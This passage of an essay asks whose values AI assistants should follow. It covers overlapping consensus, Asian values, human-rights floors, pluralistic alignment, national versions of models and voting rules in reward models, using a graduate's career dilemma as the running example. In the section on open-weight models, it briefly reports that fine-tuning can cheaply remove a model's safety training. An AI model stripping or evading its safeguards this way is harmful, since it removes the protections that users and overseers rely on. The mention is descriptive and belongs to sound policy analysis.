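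The Chinese government is badly placed to make this judgement about political views because it controls what people can read, and people's contentment doesn't show approval if the alternatives were hidden from them. A developer that profits when users depend on its assistant also has a conflict of interest. Users themselves are usually the best judges, once they have seen the alternatives they were missing.

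Outsiders can more easily justify adding an option than taking one away. A health worker could justifiably bring clean water to Nussbaum's village before anyone asked for it, because the women could still refuse to drink it. Similarly, an assistant could tell the graduate how animators earn a living after 30 and what 40-year-old officials think of their jobs. If she still wants to take the examination, it should help her prepare.

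## Are there limits that every society could accept?

Even if nobody has the right to choose an AI system's values for everyone, a developer can look for limits that everyone already accepts, and a few probably exist. Governments that agree on little else forbid people to make nerve gas, and nearly all have signed human rights treaties that go much further. But countries interpret many of those promises differently, and none of them settles which job the graduate should take.

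### Agreement for different reasons

A Catholic may oppose torture because God made every person in his image, and a utilitarian because torture causes more misery than it prevents. They can agree to ban it without settling whose reason is right. The American philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people who think carefully will still reach different religions and philosophies, so a just society needs principles that all of them can support.

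Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe put up with each other only because neither side could win. People who share a consensus keep to the rules even when they gain power, because they believe in them. A country that accepted limits on AI only while its rivals were equally strong might drop them once its own systems pulled ahead.

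*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), applies Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus to AI. Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, she could not persuade everybody of it by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who disagreed. A developer could instead follow the principles of justice that each society endorses for itself, but Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, because some societies endorse oppressive practices and a global technology is hard to divide by country. So he looks for a worldwide consensus, and his main candidate is human rights.

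The history of human rights fits the idea well. In the late 1940s the French philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where someone was amazed that people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights. The answer was that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), wanted it not to mention God so that people of every tradition could accept it.

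Gabriel sees two gaps in human rights as a guide for AI. First, most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but rights of this kind only rule things out. Rights to food, housing and health care would give a developer more to aim for, but they have much less support in practice. Second, human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so a chatbot's developer may not know what the right to a fair trial requires of them, though a court roughly does.

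The Universal Declaration includes a right to choose one's work freely. An assistant that respected this right could help the graduate's father persuade her to register for the examination, but it could not help him lock her in her room until she did.

People can also agree on words while disagreeing about what they mean. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these terms meant different things in different documents, and few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia or Latin America. One person may think that fairness only requires a system to treat people without bias, while another thinks it also depends on who ends up richer. Gabriel concludes that it might be too early to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI.

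Even a clear list of principles leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate AI answers to judges, who must decide what to do when principles conflict. It argues that current methods give raters too much discretion and that hardly anyone checks how they use it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial share of rating data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Two countries could therefore adopt the same principles but get different assistants because they hired different raters.

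Gabriel's later work puts more weight on how people arrive at principles. Gabriel (2022) argued that when AI becomes part of a society's main institutions, its use must meet a standard of public justification. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) proposed aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes. They argue that two simpler targets, following a user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete and fail to justify a system to everyone it affects. This is a good objection to an assistant that considers only the graduate's instructions, because her mother also has to live with the result.

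But a fair process doesn't avoid the dispute entirely. Gabriel's 2020 paper starts, as Rawls does, from the conviction that people are free and equal. A father who thinks parents rank above their children may reject that starting point, and then he has no reason to accept the result.

### The "Asian values" debate

Ministers from Asian governments met in Bangkok in spring 1993 to prepare for a United Nations conference in Vienna. In the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), they accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion taken into account. They also opposed making aid depend on human rights, and insisted that states should not interfere in one another's affairs.

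The ministers had a point about double standards, since Western governments often overlooked abuses by their allies that they condemned in their enemies. But the ministers did not speak for everyone in Asia. According to Green Left's *Human rights*, Asian campaign groups argued that foreign support for human rights in their countries did not encroach on national sovereignty. In the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), campaigners called official theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

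Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, gave the best-known defence of these values in Fareed Zakaria's interview *Culture Is Destiny*, which appeared in Foreign Affairs in 1994. He admired much about America but not its guns, drugs and crime, which he blamed partly on letting individuals behave as they pleased. He doubted that giving everyone one vote was best, and suggested two votes for men over 40 with families, because they would also be voting for their children. Together with his wider views on growth, his argument runs roughly like this:

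1. East Asians see a person as part of a family, not as a separate individual.
2. They put an orderly society before individual freedom.
3. Firm government provides order and makes countries rich.
4. Americans should therefore not press their political system on East Asia.

The claim about families is partly true. Nearly all Chinese survey respondents accept a duty to care for elderly parents. But Lee counted Japan as East Asian, and far fewer people accept that duty in Japan than in Italy. The claim about order is also at best partly true, since most Chinese respondents wanted more respect for authority but hardly any Japanese respondents did.

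In his lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1997) argues that no set of values unites Asia, which has about 60% of the world's people. Even East Asia, he says, is too varied for such generalisations. He also warns against comparing modern Europe with ancient Asia. Nobody in the ancient world defended equal freedom for all in its modern form, so Sen looks for parts of the idea. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves. The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BCE, wanted tolerance for everybody, including the forest tribes. Sen concedes that many Asian writers praised order and discipline, but he points out that Plato and Augustine did too.

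Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition politician who later became president, replied to Lee more directly in *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994). He agreed with Lee that nobody should force an alien system on a society where it won't work, but denied that democracy was alien to Asia. He cited the philosopher Mencius's view that a king who governed badly lost the right to rule, and the Confucian scholars who risked their lives to criticise emperors. He also observed that Asian governments interfered with families much more than Lee claimed. For example, South Korean households had to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings, and Singapore regulated chewing gum.

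Kim exaggerated the democratic past. Mencius let people reject a tyrant but gave them no regular way to choose his successor, and Kim praised the Qin dynasty, notorious for its savage punishments, for treating everyone fairly. A lecture published by ICAS, a Korean-American institute, presents the opposing view that in Confucian thought people start life with duties to a series of authorities, beginning with the family, rather than with rights. That describes a large part of the tradition, but South Koreans and Taiwanese inherited much of it and have still elected their governments for decades. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, its parliament voted against it within hours.

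Kim's forecast that democracy would flourish across Asia by about 2025 turned out less well. China is still a one-party state, and soldiers seized power in Myanmar in 2021. These failures don't prove that culture prevents democracy, since generals and ruling parties have their own reasons for opposing it.

On growth, Sen accuses Lee of choosing convenient examples. South Korea and China grew fast under authoritarian governments, but so did democratic Botswana. The policies that Sen credits for East Asia's success, such as schooling, land reform and openness to trade, don't require authoritarian government. China's enormous growth since his lecture confirms that a one-party state can get rich, but not that a country needs one-party rule to do so. In 2019 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run.

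Lee's warning against imposing a system from outside still holds, as does part of what he said about families, but neither justifies an authoritarian state. If the family comes first, a government has less reason to come between a father and his son. A developer could reasonably conclude from this debate that an assistant should take family duties seriously, but not that it should discourage Singaporeans from criticising their government.

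### Does development come first?

China's government makes a different argument for putting some rights ahead of others. In a 1991 white paper, it called subsistence the most important human right because people who can't survive can't exercise any other. It later described the rights to subsistence and development as the primary, basic human rights. The right to development is the right to take part in economic and social progress and benefit from it.

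The argument about survival is a good one, and some Western philosophers accept it. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that subsistence is a basic right because nobody can enjoy other rights without it. But he used the same reasoning to argue that physical security and some political liberties are basic rights too. A villager who receives grain only while officials feel generous doesn't have a secure right to it. She also needs some way to complain if it stops.

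Sen's best-known finding, which supports Shue, is that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Between 23 million and 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, when officials were afraid to report the truth and newspapers were not free to publish it. Political freedom can therefore help people to eat, and governments that suppress it to feed people may provide neither freedom nor food.

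The Bangkok ministers, China's among them, affirmed the right to development but called for equal emphasis on all categories of rights. Two months later, in the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), governments agreed that a lack of development can't justify restricting other human rights. The United States, which had cast the only vote against a UN declaration on the right to development in 1986, accepted that right at Vienna.

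So China's claim holds up as a claim about urgency. A poor country with money for either a clinic or a new parliament building should probably choose the clinic. But few choices between rights involve this kind of trade-off, and banning criticism of the government doesn't free up money for medicine. The argument has also weakened as China has grown richer. Its government announced in 2021 that it had ended extreme poverty, which gives it less reason to delay other rights.

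### How much obedience can a liberal tolerate?

Rawls thought liberals should accept more obedience abroad than they would at home. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described what he called decent hierarchical peoples and invented an example, Kazanistan, a Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. Its citizens don't have an equal say in government, but it doesn't attack its neighbours, it lets other faiths worship, and its judges sincerely believe that the law serves everybody's good.

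The government of Kazanistan must also consult the groups to which people belong, let them object and give them a serious reply. Rawls required it to respect a short list of human rights: life, including the means to survive, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and equal treatment of similar cases under the law. He left out equal voting rights and full freedom of speech. If a country met these conditions, he thought liberal governments should treat it as an equal and not press it to become liberal.

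This is close to what Xunzi wanted from a ruler and his ministers, except that Rawls also requires the ruler to answer. Some real states would fail the test. A government that assigned graduates to jobs, as China's did until the 1990s, might break the rule against forced occupation. Rawls did not classify China, but a government that jails its organised critics is not giving them a serious reply.

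Critics object that Rawls puts tolerance of peoples ahead of the equality of individuals. A Christian woman in Kazanistan who wants to be prime minister can complain and get a courteous answer, but she can never hold the job. It's hard to see why her equality should matter less there than in Ohio.

Rawls could reply that he was writing about foreign policy, and that pressure from outside often does more harm than good. That is a reason not to threaten Kazanistan, but it doesn't justify an American company helping its rulers keep the woman out. An assistant could apply the same distinction by respectfully explaining why some families expect obedience and helping a daughter who chose to obey, while refusing to help anyone stop her from objecting or leaving.

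### A fixed floor

In their June 2026 position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan propose factual accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law as minimum standards that would apply even without agreement and that no local majority could override. The system should solve the user's problem as competently as it can, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it could write a persuasive pitch for a salesman but could not include a made-up satisfied customer.

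The paper supports this with evidence that common practices can be bad. About nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people there commonly get jobs through personal connections. An assistant that followed local custom would help employers hire through connections. The paper also includes evidence from richer countries, citing a finding that 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

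Their most striking figures are UNICEF's estimates of violent child discipline, and they add that parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 countries and territories. UNICEF counts shouting and insults as violent discipline, so parents don't necessarily hit all of the 80% of children who suffer it in a given month. Only about 30% of adults are estimated to think physical punishment is necessary, though a majority does in some countries. The estimates are therefore a better argument against copying what people do than against copying what they believe.

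The floor also probably would not exclude this practice. Suppose a father in a country where hitting children is legal asks how to make his son obey by Friday. Accuracy requires the assistant to tell him that hitting tends to harm children. But Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal, so if he only wants quick obedience, none of the four standards clearly forbids helping him. A child's right not to suffer violence would forbid it, so Kazeev and Phan need something like human rights to reach their own conclusion.

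Kazeev and Phan admit that critics may call the floor a set of Western values left over from the Enlightenment, and that any defence of it comes from some tradition. They reply that each part can be tested against something other than people's preferences. We can check accuracy against reality and competence against results, but they think views about gender roles have no such test.

This answer doesn't work as it stands, because obedience has an external benchmark too. Anyone can check whether a son did what his father asked. A benchmark makes a standard easier to measure, but not more important. Kazeev and Phan argue more convincingly that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. The graduate and her parents all need to know the true number of posts, whichever job each of them prefers.

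Even so, these minimum standards are not neutral when they conflict with other loyalties. Confucius would let a son conceal his father's theft of a sheep, while Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to help people evade legitimate courts. Some compromise is possible because many legal systems, including China's, excuse close relatives from having to testify against each other. An assistant could explain that right to the son but couldn't write him a false alibi.

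Governments may find the floor harder to accept than families do. Kazeev and Phan would let a system obey a law that required it to omit information, as long as the developer disclosed the omission where possible, but not a law that required it to state something false. If the system couldn't stay silent instead, the developer would have to go below the floor or leave the country.

Kazeev and Phan treat disagreement between individualists and collectivists as legitimate, and think a system should adapt to it. They would call career advice incompetent if it wrongly assumed the graduate was an individualist. Limits that every society could accept would therefore protect her from false statistics and a forged rejection letter from the studio, but would not answer her main question.

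### Do secular terms exclude believers?

About three-quarters of the world's people belong to a religion, yet most writing on value alignment hardly mentions God. Gabriel sets religious beliefs aside when he lists moral views that AI might follow, though he notes they would be "the first port of call for much of humanity". A believer can object that searching for common limits in secular terms excludes her from the start.

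Suppose a devout Muslim asks an assistant whether to take out a mortgage. If the assistant only compares interest rates, it treats God's prohibition of interest as irrelevant. Treating the prohibition as one of her preferences, like wanting a large kitchen, would also be a mistake, because she believes the rule binds her whether she likes it or not.

Rawls replies that she can join an overlapping consensus without giving up her reasons. She can support a ban on torture because God forbids cruelty, and her neighbour can support it without believing in God. He also accepted religious arguments in politics as long as people eventually gave reasons that others could share. Common limits only specify what an assistant must not do. Within them, it can discuss the mortgage in terms of Islamic law and tell her about lenders who don't charge interest.

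This answers the objection for most believers, but not all. Someone who thinks that people who leave the faith go to hell may think it worse to help a friend leave than to help him poison himself. To such a believer, freedom of religion is not a neutral rule that everyone can live under. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration in 1948 partly because it objected to the right to change one's religion.

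Any limit that protects people who leave a religion will exclude some believers' views. The same limit would stop an atheist official from using an assistant to track down worshippers at an illegal church, so it doesn't exclude those views for being religious. A developer can defend this limit as fair, but can't claim that everybody accepts it.

### Which limits have real agreement?

The table covers limits that a developer might apply worldwide. Governments agree on a limit "in words" if nearly all of them endorse it, and "in application" if they also mostly agree on what it forbids.

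| An AI system should not help anyone to: | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|
| make chemical or biological weapons | In application: nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban them. |
| make sexual images of real children | Mostly in application: laws differ on details such as age limits. |
| enslave people | Mostly in application: governments still disagree about some forced labour, such as prison work. |
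| hurt children | In words only: every UN member except the United States has ratified a treaty against violence towards children, but many of them let parents hit theirs. |
| discriminate unfairly | In words only: Chinese and American rules both forbid it but conflict over how to prevent it. |
| deceive people | In words only: people disagree about hiding a diagnosis from a patient, and governments about what a system may leave out. |
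| deprive people of food | In words only: governments disagree about who must provide it and which freedoms may wait. |
| punish people for leaving a religion | Not fully agreed even in words. |

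## Could each country or user have an AI system with its own values?

Shared limits don't settle the graduate's question, so developers might let the answer vary between countries or users, as they already can to some extent. But someone still has to decide whose values an assistant follows when a daughter disagrees with her parents, or a citizen with the government. An assistant that simply obeys its user favours autonomy, while one built for a country favours whoever speaks for that country. Either choice is harder to enforce when anyone can download a model and change it.

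### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or adapt to several value systems instead of one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three forms of it:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large numbers of people would agree with it.
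- A steerably pluralistic model adopts a requested outlook, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy, and answers consistently with it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of people in Sichuan would tell the graduate to sit the examination, the model recommends it about 60% of the time.

Matching a population is useful for predicting survey results, the kind of use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. It would be an odd way to give advice, because chance would decide whether the graduate heard the majority's opinion or the minority's.

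All three forms require somebody to first make value judgments about which answers are reasonable, which outlooks a user may request and which population counts. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whose answers a general product such as ChatGPT should match.

Researchers have since built systems of each kind. An early one, Modular Pluralism (2024), combined a general model with smaller models that each represented a community. It summarised what the community models wrote to present a range of views, and weighted each one by its community's share of the population to match that population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this approach assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained a single small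 model to present several perspectives.

A long list of perspectives is not necessarily a good one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, propose two measures:

coverage = supported views the model presents ÷ all supported views

validity = supported views the model presents ÷ all views the model presents

Suppose interviews in Chengdu find support for four answers: sit the examination, join the studio, try both, or refuse both and live cheaply. An assistant gives the first three and adds two that nobody supported: emigrate, or borrow money to open a studio. Its coverage is 3/4, because it gave three of the four supported answers, and its validity is 3/5, because three of its five answers have support. Listing every answer it could think of could raise its coverage but would probably lower its validity.

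Today's models leave out some views. *POW* (2025), a study of the political positions that models will express, found that most seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right views. Models can also stop being even-handed when the task changes. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that they gave balanced answers to open questions but took definite positions when acting as judges, even on whether to watch sport on television. The graduate might therefore get a fair list of options but a firm verdict when asking which is best.

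Ordinary training may make models less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that it moves a model's answers further from the distribution of answers in a population. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were poor at adapting to new information in a conversation, such as examples of someone's opinions. A different training method usually kept this ability at the level of a model trained only to predict text.

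When asked to imitate a group of people, a model can also change its answers without getting closer to what those people think. To show that it represents them, researchers need to compare its answers with the ones those people give. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 works that met their criteria for stating both a form of pluralism and whose views it should represent. None of the 29 tested coverage separately for particular countries or social groups, so there is little evidence on whether an assistant could give the graduate the full range of views held by people in China.

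### The graduate's question under five designs

The table summarizes what five assistants might tell her. The assistant with a fixed ranking puts autonomy first. For the one that follows her own values, suppose she has written that she wants creative work but couldn't bear to let her parents down.

| The assistant follows | Gist of its answer |
|---|---|
| one fixed ranking | "It's your life, so take the studio job if you want it. Tell your parents gently, and show them how you'll pay the rent." |
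| a range of answers | "Some people would sit the examination for security, or because their parents asked. Others would join the studio while they are young. Here is the best case for each." |
| her own stated values | "Sit the examination once, since letting your parents down would trouble you so much. Ask whether the studio can wait for the result." |
| her country's majority values | "Most people in China want children to be independent, and nearly all expect them to care for elderly parents. A secure salary would help you do both, so sit the examination." |
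| her state's rules | "Both jobs contribute to society, and hard work brings rewards in either. Here is how to register and prepare." |

The fixed ranking suits people who share it. It is also predictable, since the mother would get the same advice as her daughter if she asked. The graduate's parents lose, because the assistant gives their request little weight. If the developer had put obedience first, the graduate would lose instead. American and Chinese models chose so similarly in Huang's study that users may already have something close to one fixed ranking.

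An AI system that gives a range of answers lets the graduate hear her parents' case from a source she isn't arguing with. It serves her less well if she wanted a recommendation, and it serves people with unusual views even worse. If a developer included only answers that at least a tenth of the public supported, lying flat might be left out, even if it would suit her. But if the developer included every answer, poor arguments would look as respectable as good ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that this has been difficult for models.

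An assistant that follows a user's own values should suit her best, as long as she knows what they are. If she describes them just after a quarrel with her mother, she may leave out how much her mother matters to her. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that training on people's preferences can produce flattering agreement. She might then hear only her own opinion, even if the model could have presented many others. Her parents would also depend on her to describe them fairly to the assistant.

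If an AI system followed the majority in each country, its developer would effectively choose the advice by choosing the survey question. Chinese respondents' preference for independent children could support taking the studio job, while their sense of duty to elderly parents could support taking the examination. Either way, graduates who disagree with the majority would get advice based on values they don't hold.

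The state gains most from an assistant that follows its rules, because the assistant won't contradict it. A cautious developer might also make the assistant as positive about hard work as the government wants bloggers to be. The graduate and her parents would be worse off if the assistant then didn't mention how few candidates get a post.

### Does obeying the user avoid the question?

A developer might hope to avoid choosing values by building an assistant that does what its user asks, within a few safety rules. OpenAI argues along these lines that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to follow only instructions it thought good for society. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI says the model should write it, and counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification.

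Such an assistant is fairly neutral about what people choose, but it assumes that they should choose for themselves. OpenAI defends the design by saying that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Someone who thinks parents should decide their children's careers does not share that starting point, and neither does a government that assigns graduates to jobs.

Under this design, the graduate gets an assistant that will compare contracts, find her a room near the studio and draft the message to her mother. Her mother could get the same help with her side of the argument, but neither assistant would work for the family as a whole. The state can influence the assistants only through the law and whatever the developer has agreed to.

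The design favours whoever gives the instructions. If the graduate's father used OpenAI's models to build an app for the household, his instructions would outrank hers, although OpenAI's rules against manipulation would limit what he could do. But people mostly use these assistants alone, on their own accounts, so obeying the user usually means siding with the individual.

A defender of the design could reply that the graduate can tell the assistant to weigh her parents' wishes. She might write, "They gave up a lot for me, so treat what they want as a strong reason, even when I complain about them." *Positive Alignment* calls this "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act on her deeper goals. It contrasts this with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals for her.

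The design therefore leaves room for obedience, but she can withdraw her consent at any time. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. If she tells the assistant in October to hold her to her promise to sit the examination, then tells it a week before the examination to forget the promise, it should follow the later instruction. So the design also favours her current wishes over her earlier decisions.

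That may still be the right design for an adult who wants advice about her own life, because she has the strongest claim to decide. But this is a moral argument for autonomy, and a developer who relies on it should say so instead of calling the assistant neutral.

### National versions

In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Gardels argues that people's ideas of a good life are too varied for one universal model. He associates Silicon Valley with the free individual and China with a Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist idea of people as part of a community, though he admits this is a simplification. He expects each large cultural zone to make its AI systems respect its own sensitivities.

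Gardels asked Kai-Fu Lee, a leading AI entrepreneur in China, whether censorship would stop Chinese models from describing reality accurately. Lee replied that different cultures censor different things. In Gardels's account of the comparison, China may suppress criticism of the Party, Western culture discourages some speech about race and gender, and Islamic countries forbid blasphemy against the Prophet Muhammad.

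Lee is right that Western models have restrictions too, but both sets of models could be inaccurate, so this doesn't answer the question. The comparison also leaves out who imposes the restrictions and whether people can object. If an American company makes its model too cautious about race, critics can say so publicly and customers can try a competitor. China's government imposes its restrictions on every public AI service and limits what people may say against it. That makes it hard to tell whether the restrictions reflect Chinese culture or only what the Party wants.

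The boundaries between cultural zones are also hard to draw. Gardels quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, as saying that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so, but the surveys do show a difference on family duty, which far more French people than Americans accept. But if that difference justifies a French model, people in Brittany or French Muslims could ask for their own. A French developer also doesn't guarantee French values, since models from different countries tend to express similar values.

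Switzerland has built a national model, Apertus. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), its developers wanted Switzerland to keep control of an important technology, and made the model fully open so that places with fewer resources could adapt it. *Apertus* (2025) describes how they wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, based on Swiss and international constitutional norms. They surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who generally agreed with the charter, and then used another model to judge answers against it during training. This is more than many developers have done, but 163 people cannot speak for about nine million, and those surveyed were agreeing with principles someone else had written rather than choosing their own.

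In Switzerland, which has four national languages, the service people get from an AI model can depend on the language they use. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss referendums to many models. When the researchers supplied more context, Grok refused at least half of the questions in French but only about a quarter in German. Differences between the models' French and German answers did not follow the voting differences between French-speaking and German-speaking regions, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate link.

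A model can match a national average while making large errors about minorities. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group but 20% of the other think graduates should follow their parents' wishes. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the national average of 50%.

Dissenters have more to fear from national versions of an AI system than from one built on a poor average of people's values. In February 2026, Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, with changes where Emirati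 law prohibits certain content.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on national versions. In ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, adaptation to a country may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, the answer must say what kind of information is missing and why. This rule is valuable because a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But it may not cover a version built for a government, and it doesn't help a gay teenager who has nowhere else to ask.

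Migrants raise a different problem. If the graduate moved to Milan to study animation, her assistant could follow the values of Italy, where she lives, or China, where she is a citizen. An assistant with Italian values might ignore the family she still phones every Sunday, while one with Chinese values could impose Chinese restrictions on her abroad. She might also care more about the views of other animators than about those of either country.

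Choosing values by country also encourages stereotyping. A developer who assumed that Chinese people value obedience might have the assistant tell a Chinese user to do as her parents say, even though few Chinese survey respondents chose obedience as a quality for children. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer alike. Hard work would be a good test, since Chinese and American respondents valued it about equally. If a model rated hard work much higher when answering as a Chinese person than as an American, it would show a difference that the survey did not find.

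The case for national versions is strongest for language, law and local facts. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. The graduate would want an assistant that knew the Chinese examination, but she doesn't need it to assume that she shares the majority view in her country about parents.

### Models that anyone can change

All these designs become less secure if users can alter the model. Users can alter open-weight models because the developers publish the numbers that determine the models' answers. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. One open Chinese model is Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026. It rivals leading American models on several benchmarks. China presents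 such models to developing countries as a way to avoid depending on the United States.

Anyone with the skill and computing power can change the values of a model whose weights are public by fine-tuning it on new example answers, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. A government could use the same method to add censorship. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used it to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

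OpenAI also adapts ChatGPT to a country by training it further, according to Albergotti. But it keeps the model on its own computers and can refuse a government's request or withdraw the product. Moonshot can't take Kimi K3 back from people who have already downloaded it. China's rules for public AI services in the mainland don't apply to a copy that a company runs in Nairobi. Nobody can make every modified copy meet the accuracy and honesty standards that Kazeev and Phan propose.

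Governments that import these models can adapt them without asking a foreign company, but so can their citizens. Albergotti expects AI to be harder for countries to control than social media was, because some open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Opposition groups could share versions critical of authoritarian rulers. Parents could also secretly train an assistant to recommend obedience and give it to their daughter.

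Individual users gain less control than they might expect. The graduate probably doesn't know how to retrain a model, and retraining the largest ones takes far more computing power than she has. She could download a version that a stranger had modified, but if the stranger hasn't published a specification, she might know less about that version's values than about ChatGPT's. Retraining a model on political questions may also barely change its advice about work and family.

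## Could the world's people choose the values together?

The world's people could choose an AI system's default values together, instead of leaving the choice to a company, a government or whoever last modified the model. But somebody would first have to decide whose votes count, which answers people choose between and how to combine their rankings, and any of these decisions can change the winner. In developers' experiments, participants have agreed widely on general principles. But the developers have asked much less about conflicts between principles, such as the graduate's, and seem to have included nobody living in China.

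### Whose votes count?

Suppose the world has only two countries. Country X has 1,400 million people, 60% of whom want AI assistants to favour deference to parents. Country Y has 340 million people, 20% of whom want this. The assistant has 100 million users in X and 200 million in Y, and the users in each country are split in the same proportions as its population. The table shows how much support deference gets under three ways of counting.

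| What has equal weight | Calculation | Support for deference |
|---|---|---|
| each person | (840 million + 68 million) ÷ 1,740 million | 52% |
| each country | (60% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 40% |
| each user | (60 million + 40 million) ÷ 300 million | 33% |

Deference wins only in the first row, although everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Counting people treats everyone alike but lets one very large country outvote many small ones. Counting countries, as the United Nations General Assembly does, protects small countries but gives each person in Y about four times the influence of a person in X.

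Counting users gives the decision to the people who get the advice. It leaves out the graduate's mother, who has to live with what her daughter decides, and anyone who can't afford the service. It also lets a company choose whose values count, since the company decides where to sell. A developer's promise to follow the public's values is therefore vague until the developer says how it will count those values.

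### Majorities that go round in a circle

Even with equal votes, a majority may not have a consistent ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the values like this:

- success, obedience, autonomy
- obedience, autonomy, success
- autonomy, success, obedience

Two-thirds of the voters prefer success to obedience, two-thirds prefer obedience to autonomy, and two-thirds prefer autonomy to success. Whichever value the assistant puts first, two-thirds of the voters would prefer a particular other value. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but combining the rankings produces a circle.

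The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever chairs the vote, because the value held back until the second round always wins. If the chair first puts success against obedience, success wins and then loses to autonomy. If the chair starts with obedience against autonomy, obedience wins and then loses to success.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. He showed that with three or more options, only a rule that lets one voter decide everything can always produce a consistent ranking, respect any preference that all voters share, and rank each pair of options solely by how voters rank those two.

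### The voting rule inside a reward model

AI developers already combine people's rankings, often without calling it a vote. In preference training, they usually use raters' comparisons to build a reward model, which scores answers so the assistant can learn to write high-scoring ones.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons can rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Real data only approximate this, so the result describes a tendency. This tendency arises because the reward model is trained on which answer won each comparison, but not on who the rater was.

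Suppose 100 raters rank three pieces of advice for the graduate. A Borda count gives each piece of advice two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for last.

| Advice | Points from each of 55 raters | Points from each of 45 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to your parents | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| Decide for yourself | 1 | 2 | 145 |
| Cut your parents off | 0 | 1 | 45 |

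"Decide for yourself" wins because all 100 raters prefer it to cutting the parents off, even though 55 of them prefer "defer to your parents." Nobody ranked cutting the parents off first, but if the developer had left that answer out, deference would have won by 55 to 45.

The result could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranked "decide for yourself" last, while 45 raters ranked deference last. But the raters didn't agree to settle the matter this way, and the developer may not realise that it has chosen a voting rule.

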